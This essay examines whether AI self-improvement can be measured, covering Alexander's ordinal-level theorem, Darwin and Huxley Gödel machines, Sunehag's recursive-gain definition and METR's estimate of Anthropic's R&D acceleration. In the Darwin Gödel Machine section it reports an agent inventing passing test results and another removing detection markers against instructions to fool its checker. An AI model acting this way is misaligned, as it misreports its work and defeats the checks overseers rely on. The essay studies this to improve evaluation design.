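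Counting down always ends, unlike counting up. The first step down from ω has to land on a finite number. That number can be a million or a trillion, but only finitely many steps remain after it.

Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print programs. The program "End" prints nothing and stands for 0. A program that prints "End" stands for 1, and a program that prints that one stands for 2. A program that prints every program in this sequence, running forever, stands for ω. Any program built up this way, printing only programs that stand for ordinals, stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. The ordinals with such programs are the computable ordinals. No program can print exactly the full set of these programs, because it would then belong to the set, and the ordinal it stands for would have to be greater than itself.

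The agent is highly idealised. It sits in an empty room and spends eternity listing the facts it knows. These facts are all true and include all their logical consequences. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it recognises a program. An agent that recognises only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on is at level ω. If it also sees the pattern and recognises the program for ω, its level is at least ω + 1.

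The later paper *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that each big step up this ladder takes creativity and an ability to generalise. Alexander admits that the ladder measures only one kind of intelligence and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

### Why a parent outranks its offspring

Suppose an agent X designs another agent Y by itself. X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. Alexander proves that X must then have a higher level than Y.

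1. Y is a program, so some program P prints exactly the ordinal programs that Y would list if it had forever.
2. X knows Y's code and can therefore write P. It does not have to run either of them.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really does stand for an ordinal.
4. It follows that P stands for an ordinal too, and X knows this.
5. That ordinal is the smallest one above all those Y recognises, which is Y's level. X's level is above every ordinal it recognises, so it is higher than Y's.

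If Y is at level ω, for example, then P stands for ω and X is at least at level ω + 1.

If Y designs a third agent in the same way, that agent's level is lower still. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the chain must end. The theorem does not determine when, and a chain that starts at an infinite level can have any finite length. The theorem also applies to an agent that modifies itself, with the old version treated as the parent, and to an agent that picks its offspring at random from a list of designs it knows to be truthful.

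The first paper concludes that this "seems to disprove, or at least severely limit" an intelligence explosion. But the theorem limits what X can know about an agent it builds, not what it can build. X may well build an agent with a higher level than its own, as long as it does not know for certain that this agent is truthful. For example, an agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but the copy has the same level, so by the theorem the agent cannot know that the copy is truthful. Alexander explains this by a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to which an idealised truthful agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In practice, a designer might have excellent evidence that a successor is reliable without the certainty the proof needs.

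### Several parents and real systems

Alexander points out a way around the theorem. Two agents could each write half of a new agent's code and keep that half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the new agent, but neither knows its whole code, so it may have a higher level than either parent. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which states that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

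However, if a single agent created both parents, and could work out the grandchild's code and truthfulness from theirs, the grandchild must have a lower level than that agent. A population descended from one AI would not avoid this limit merely by splitting up the work.

Real systems violate most of the assumptions. Language models produce false statements, and an agent that wrongly accepts a program as standing for an ordinal has no level in Alexander's scheme. Language models also miss many consequences of their knowledge and have only finite time to find them. A successor usually keeps learning after its parent builds it, too. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, and that one could tell the parent about them. But then the parent would have learned something too, so the successor would no longer be compared with the agent that built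 it.

### A successor that is only faster

Suppose a Go program rewrites itself so that it chooses the same moves in a hundredth of the time. Υ does not depend on computing time, so it stays the same. K also stays the same, because the shortest program with that behaviour has not changed. An idealised agent that became similarly faster would stay at the same level on Alexander's scale, because it would list the same facts over an eternity. Alexander explicitly allows that offspring may be much faster than their parents and better at solving problems in real time.

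The result is different if the program uses the time it saves. Suppose it has a minute for each move and used to examine 10,000 positions in that minute. It can now examine the same 10,000 in 0.6 seconds and stop, or it can use the full minute to examine a million and probably find better moves.

| Measure | Same decisions, a hundred times faster | Uses the saved time to search further |
|---|---|---|
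| Υ | unchanged | can rise |
| K | unchanged | changes by a few bits, for the new search setting |
| Alexander's level | unchanged | unchanged, if both versions would list the same facts in unlimited time |

Even the first kind of speed-up can improve an agent's results when there is a deadline. If the rules allow one minute per move, the old version, which needs five, loses every game on time, while the new version needs only three seconds and meets the limit. None of the three measures includes such a deadline, but a practical test can.

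Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, and concludes that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that the two are different, because a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. The argument surely holds for dogs, but whether it holds for an AI system depends on whether the system's algorithm can use the extra time well, as Hutter says of extra computing power in general. A Go program that searches ahead can use the time to search further.

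## Whether self-improvement can be tested without a universal score

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. The best-known rules compare two versions of the program at a chosen job, without using universal intelligence, Υ, or any other general score. Such programs therefore test the sceptic's first premise, that nobody can improve a system on purpose without measuring its intelligence. Most of the difficulty lies in making the comparison between versions trustworthy.

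### The Gödel machine and its proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher running in parallel. The proof searcher works from axioms, or statements assumed to be true, that describe the hardware, the initial code, the resources each computing step uses and what the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

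The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine switches to the rewrite.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so a rewrite has to beat every alternative the machine would otherwise find later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected total reward to 110 but end the search, while a machine that kept searching would soon find a rewrite that would raise it to 130. Waiting is then better, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false.

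The machine has to prove which utility is higher, but it doesn't have to calculate either one. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, and it may be easy to prove that this is worth the short time it takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are. The rewrite might leave Υ unchanged, but it counts as an improvement here because the utility function penalizes taking more time.

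A proof of this kind also answers the sceptic's fourth premise, that every self-modification reopens the question. Expected utility covers the rest of the machine's life, including any rewrites the new version will make, so the proof already accounts for them.

The machine may be unable to find a proof for some useful rewrites. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the machine's axioms, if consistent, leave some true statements unprovable, and a target theorem may be one of them. Or a proof may exist but take more time or memory than the machine has. In either case, the machine has to skip the rewrite. Schmidhuber thinks Rice's theorem matters less, because it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

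The obstacle for today's AI systems is more basic, because nobody knows how to write adequate axioms for them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. A Gödel machine can record its observations as theorems and reason about probabilities, so its proofs can use experimental results, but only if an axiom states how past results bear on future ones. Schmidhuber remarks that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, humans cannot do much either. That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely keep changes because they did well in tests.

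### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with coding benchmarks. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, and all the improvements are to the Python code. The main experiment ran for 80 rounds.

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
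2. OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent wrote the improvement into its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 coding tasks and, if it could still edit code, another 50. The strongest children attempted 140 more.
5. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

A child did not have to outscore its parent to join the archive. Its score mattered only when the system chose the next parent, and even weak agents had some chance of being chosen. Under the published formula, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children yet. This helped because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

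On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A drop like this is expected when a search picks the best of many noisy scores, and the agent may also have overfitted to those 50 tasks.

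Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system as controls.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any rounds | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

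The control in which the starting agent made every modification provides the most evidence about recursion. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench without recursion, so only the other 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain are evidence that better agents are also better at making improvements. The full system also produced more agents that could still edit code, 41 of 80 (51.3%) compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the control, which is a little more evidence for this.

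Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used in the search, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%. The same evolved agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot before. But the best Polyglot agent led the starting agent by only 1.3 points on one other model and 1.2 on another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as transfer too, though gaps that small could easily be noise.

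They also describe a case in which an agent gamed its test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To let the system fix this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it actually used a tool. A checking program then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the false reports. Another got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the checker found nothing while the invented results continued. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

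### How many games a small gain takes

A rise from 20% to 50% on 200 tasks is far too large to be luck. Most single changes to a mature system have much smaller effects, and the number of tests needed to detect an effect grows quickly as it gets smaller. The calculation is simple for chess engines, because two versions can play each other and counting the wins doesn't require a general measure of intelligence.

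Suppose a new version plays 10,000 games against the old one, with no draws, and wins 5,050. If the two were equally strong, the number of wins would vary around 5,000 with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The result is one standard deviation above 5,000, and a new version that was no stronger than the old one would win at least 5,050 games about 16% of the time.

The usual 95% standard requires a result 1.96 standard deviations from chance. If the new version really wins 50.5% of its games, its expected lead over an even score after n games is 0.005n wins, while the standard deviation is 0.5√n. The two sides of the requirement are equal when

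0.005n = 1.96 × 0.5√n

which gives √n = 196 and n = 38,416. Even a match of that length would miss the standard about half the time, since the average result only just reaches it. A tester who wants to succeed four times in five needs about 78,500 games.

The number of games needed to confirm an improvement falls with the square of the gain, so a version that wins 55% of its games needs about 384. Ten successive changes that each win 50.5% of games against the previous version add up to roughly a 55% win rate against the original, if gains combine as chess ratings assume. A tester can therefore confirm that the tenth version is better than the original with about a hundredth of the games needed to confirm that any one change helped.

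A loop that tries many changes is likely to pass one of them by luck, so the tester should run a second match for the apparent winner and judge it only by that result.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the success of descendants

Playing more games makes a score more precise, but even a precise score may not show which version should produce the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better, since self-modification is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only weak support for it. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that improved little, while the descendants of some lower-scoring agents improved more.

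The guides that earlier systems used, based on an agent's own benchmark performance, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the agent's long-term success at self-improvement. A new guide, built from the results of the agent's descendants, had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Using those results gives the new guide an advantage in matching descendants' success, so the low figures for the old guides are more informative.

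The new guide uses the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system counts the tests that all members of an agent's clade have passed and divides by the total number they have taken. In the following example, each agent has taken ten tests.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 30, or 0.30 |
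| Agent D | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30, or 0.60 |

Agent C has the higher individual score, but D has the higher clade estimate. The system chooses parents partly at random, so agents with high estimates are the most likely to be chosen, but those with few results still have a chance. It also tests promising agents more often, which gives the best members of the clade more weight in each estimate.

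The estimate stands in for the expected quality of the best agent in a clade when the search ends, which nobody can observe during the search. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every self-modification uses one unit of it. It does not show how close the practical estimate comes to the exact value.

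On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.67% of the tasks, while the two earlier methods reached 53.33% and 50%. These percentages would fit 34, 32 and 30 tasks out of 60, which would make the lead over the nearest rival two tasks. The saving in computation is more impressive, because the system needed 2.38 times fewer processor hours. With a stronger model, its best agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark.

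This result weakens the case for a universal score. Υ gives very little weight to environments that involve rewriting coding agents. Even if someone could calculate Υ exactly, a few dozen tests of an agent's children might well be a better guide to whether that agent should become a parent.

### Four rounds of A-Evolve-Training

The Gödel-style coding agents do not change their language models. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that does change a model, by further training a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents worked separately. One repeated the standard training to measure how much results vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different change to the data or the training method. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the plan for the next round.

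The system had an internal score, which its agents could calculate at any time, and a score on the public leaderboard of an Nvidia reasoning contest.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds the internal and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the agents worked on the model's weakest subject, equation puzzles, and raised its score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When agents tried reducing the weight of equation puzzles in the training data, the internal score for that subject fell but the leaderboard score did not. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while improving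 the leaderboard score. The final leaderboard score of 0.86 was 0.01 below the best human entry and placed eighth among roughly 4,000.

If the internal score had been the only test, the third round would have looked like the best of the four. The outside score prevented that mistake. But the system checked the leaderboard after every round and used it to override the internal score, so by the end the leaderboard had become part of the search, which weakens it as a test. Shi and colleagues also ran the whole process only once, so the final change of 0.01 could be luck.

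It is doubtful that this was recursive self-improvement. The model that the agents trained never took over their work, and every round began again from the same starting model and training code, which people had checked beforehand. Only the plan and a list of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues had first let agents build on one another's unfinished work, but unnoticed variations accumulated until the researchers could no longer tell which changes had helped. Restarting made the rounds comparable but removed most of what a recursive process would need to pass from one round to the next.

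Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* discusses the experiment and quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who calls the idea of AIs building ever better AIs by themselves "nonsense". Bentley argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection about hardware is fair for systems like this one, which depend on people for their computers. But nobody requires exhaustive testing of other technology, and a sample of tasks can support a claim about average performance.

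### Sunehag's definition of recursive gain

None of these experiments directly measured whether improvement got easier. In *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a definition that makes this the test. Under this definition, a round of improvement shows positive recursive gain only if the old system helped produce the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about. The new system must also be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a larger improvement with the same work and information.

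Suppose a chess-playing program that also designs chess engines uses 1,000 hours of computing to produce a successor that beats it in 55% of games. Recursive gain is positive if the successor needs fewer than 1,000 hours to produce an engine that beats it in 55% of games, because improvement has then become easier. If the successor needs 1,500 hours, it plays better chess but has not become better at making improvements of that size.

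Each new engine has to be compared with the system that produced it. If the task were only to build an engine that beats the original program in 55% of games, the successor, which already does this, could submit a copy of itself, and the work required would fall to almost nothing without any progress.

When the procedure depends on chance, as training a model does, a single successful run is weak evidence. In that case, Sunehag compares how much work each version needs to reach the same probability of success. An experimenter could run each version many times, for 800 hours each time, and count how often it produces a 55% improvement.

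Sunehag calls positive recursive gain "recursive improvement" when it continues over several generations with the same judge and the same way of counting work. The work needed for an improvement of a fixed size cannot keep shrinking forever. A task that takes 1,000 steps can get shorter at most 999 times, since each saving is at least one step and at least one step must remain. A longer series needs larger improvements or different conditions.

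The paper gives an artificial example that meets the definition. A program searches an unsorted catalogue and keeps the partial sorting it does along the way, so later searches take less work. If an experimenter undoes the first division of the catalogue made in a round, the next round takes as much work as that one did, so the saving comes from what the earlier version left behind. Real AI systems are harder to take apart, but an experimenter can run a similar test by removing a tool that an agent built for itself and checking whether its next improvement takes more work.

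This definition requires no universal score. Someone must still choose the improvement task and decide what counts as comparable, so a positive result shows only that the system got better at improving for that purpose.

### Designing a test over several generations

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the September 2026 survey, compares existing studies by their resource controls, independent testing, tests of transfer and number of rounds. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Demonstrating that would require stricter controls than any of the experiments above used.

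A test of recursive self-improvement would run two series side by side. In one, each new version makes the next. In the other, the original version makes all the changes, with the same amount of computation, number of attempts and human help. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 19 points even without recursion, so only a difference between the two series can be credited to recursion. The computation counted should include what the finished agents use on their tasks. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes was to attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer, which uses more computation, so part of its higher score may come from the extra computation. Sunehag also recommends counting human and machine work separately, because a new version may save researchers' time while using far more computation.

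The tasks that decide the final result should play no part in the search. The o1 model that proposed changes for the Darwin Gödel Machine saw the official hidden tests for the tasks that agents had failed. It was instructed to suggest only changes that would help on any project, but its suggestions could still have included information about those tasks. A tester can avoid this by keeping a separate set of tasks and using it only once, after the search ends.

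*FreeEvolve* (2026) points out that most studies, including the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine, check whether the finished agent works on new tasks or models. A test of recursion has to check whether the improvement procedure works elsewhere. For example, researchers could have the first and tenth versions of a system improve an agent for a subject neither has worked on, such as mathematics, and compare how much each one improves it. This question is more interesting for newer systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the archive and the method of choosing parents, whereas Hyperagents can edit its improvement procedure too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

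The judge has to be out of the system's reach. The agent that deleted its markers was able to because the code it was allowed to rewrite included part of the measuring equipment. But a judge that never changes eventually becomes too easy or stops measuring what matters. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that switches to a different way of observing the model when progress stalls, since a plateau may mean that the model has stopped improving or that the test no longer detects its improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention in their review of self-improving language models, develops its judges along with its agents, one period at a time. After the judge changes, the tester has to score the old versions again.

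A test should cover more than one generation, because a first success does not show whether the next will be larger or smaller. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), a small language model was trained for three rounds on material it had generated itself, with 10,000 queries in each round. Its scores rose every round, but by less each time. Small losses can also build up unnoticed, as in Moser and colleagues' example of the time-limited gate. The loop in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* accepts a change that improves one score even if others drop slightly. This is reasonable when scores are noisy, but a tester should then compare every version with the original as well as with the previous one.

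The whole series also needs repeating, since one lucky discovery early on can raise the scores of every version that descends from it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the average is about 35% to 46%. When the starting agent made all the changes itself, it reached 28.0%, which is below that range but appears to come from a single run. Each SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, so repeating both series ten times would take 40 weeks if done one after another, though a laboratory with enough computers could do the runs at the same time.

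## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

A fair test of recursion needs a second series in which the original version makes all the changes. An AI laboratory cannot easily run such a series on its own research, because it would need another laboratory with the same staff and chips but without the newer AI. The real laboratory's progress depends on people, computing power and AI systems, and all three change at once. Evaluators therefore measure how fast the laboratory's models are improving and try to estimate how much of any change in pace is due to AI.

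METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt so far to measure this speedup. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The evidence METR could publish comes largely from a capability index, so the meaning of "twice as fast" depends on how such an index works.

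### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely shows a trend for long before it saturates. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so the scale can continue when one benchmark saturates. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI.

The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different exams. A common form predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

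score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while an index estimates difficulty from the AI scores. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results. The index can compare two models that took none of the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

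Suppose that a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 170.

| Capability of the model | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |

A rise from 160 to 170 on the index corresponds to a gain of only 7 percentage points on the easier benchmark but 23 on the harder one. Above 170, the easier benchmark is nearly saturated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

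### Equal steps and equal progress

The zero point and unit of an index are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every a. These changes also don't affect the ratio between two growth rates, so growth that was twice as fast remains twice as fast. But an analyst could also stretch one part of the scale more than another, which would change the ratio.

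The table shows three imaginary models, each released a year after the one before, on an index and on two stretched versions of it.

| | Index score, s | log₂(s − 90) | 2^(s/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 3.3 | 1,024 |
| Second model | 110 | 4.3 | 2,048 |
| Third model | 130 | 5.3 | 8,192 |
| Second year's gain divided by the first year's | 2 | 1 | 6 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. In the second year, the rate of progress doubled on the index, stayed constant on another scale, and rose sixfold on the third. The usual reason for preferring the index is that the item-response formula fits the scores, but a stretched scale with differently shaped curves would fit them equally well. Fithian found a similar problem with time horizons, where successive tenfold increases were not equally difficult.

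Anthropic's safety policy partly avoids this difficulty because its threshold, two years' progress in one, is measured in time. The index is used only to work out how long the old trend would have taken to reach a given score. Stretching the scale therefore makes no difference if one knows how the old trend would have continued. Nobody can observe that, so analysts usually extend a straight line. Their estimate still depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

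Anyone measuring a speed-up also has to decide where the old trend ends. On Anthropic's index, the line through the company's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to five months of progress, but the later Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Forecasting AI Futures reports that the growth ratio around Mythos Preview was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where one puts the break between the two trends.

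Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. Progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best fit was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, though several other curves also fitted each measure well. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

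Other units have a clearer meaning outside the tests. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration in terms of growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute has doubled. Even so, some of the forecasters in the study seem to have understood "acceleration" differently. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity does not saturate as exam scores do, but it reveals little about whether a model can plan an experiment.

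### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

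Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much its staff used AI, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. thezvi lists further data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and notes that the company withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

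The main published result is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

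The wider range is more realistic because the result depends on the index, the break in the trend and the choice of models, and the statistical interval assumes that all three are correct.

| What the estimate includes | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| The same, under other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
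| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure is higher because it added models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Someone who followed only public releases would have seen weaker evidence of a change.

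Bot Mutiny reports at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores understate its progress relative to theirs. Rodriguez reports that almost all of METR's reanalyses came out near two, and that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the claim but was convinced after checking it against public data.

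### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called the figure very uncertain. This is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace would have risen to 1.18 without it. AI would therefore have multiplied the company's pace of progress by about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18).

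METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Increases in compute contributed to progress, but they had done so in earlier years too. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing suggests that AI may have contributed, although METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

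By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, having done almost none earlier in the year. But most of the gain still seems to come from AI assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

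The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the size of the effect. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that the index supports an acceleration of only about 1.4 after adjusting for that jump. Todd considers the same explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

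Ord's reading is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence about training compute, and the data that could settle the matter are not public. METR says that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence it found ambiguous. The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, partly because METR had reason to be sceptical. Research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power, so METR had thought any marked acceleration would be surprising. The case for a factor of 2 rather than 1.4 is much weaker for anyone outside the two organisations.

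METR also gave reasons it might be wrong in either direction. AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated changes in what models could do in practice. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez notes that AI's benchmark scores had not accelerated much, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

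### What developers believe about their own speed

Another approach is to measure how much faster AI makes individual people and estimate the overall speedup from that. The most reliable method is a randomised trial. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) discusses one that METR ran in early 2025, in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

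The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, which suggests one way AI help can slow developers down.

The trial is a poor guide to the effect of AI today, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker and the developers already knew their projects thoroughly. It is still useful as evidence that self-reports are unreliable, because developers who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

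METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers new data from a follow-up. METR thought it likely that AI now helped developers more than in early 2025, but the experiment had become harder to interpret. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they left those tasks out or declined to take part. If these were the tasks on which AI helped most, the results from the remaining tasks would understate its effect. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer are willing as AI becomes more useful.

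Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls in October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was about double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. The 2025 trial is another reason for caution, although a twelvefold gain is surely too large to be entirely an illusion.

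Counts of code do not depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under standard economic assumptions, a researcher's total output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

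A simple calculation shows why the overall gain is well below eightfold. Suppose coding took a third of a researcher's time before and still does, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A standard economic formula for such cases raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work, which gives 8^(1/3) = 2. If coding was a quarter of the work, the result is about 1.7. If the new code is wordier than the old, the gain is smaller in both cases.

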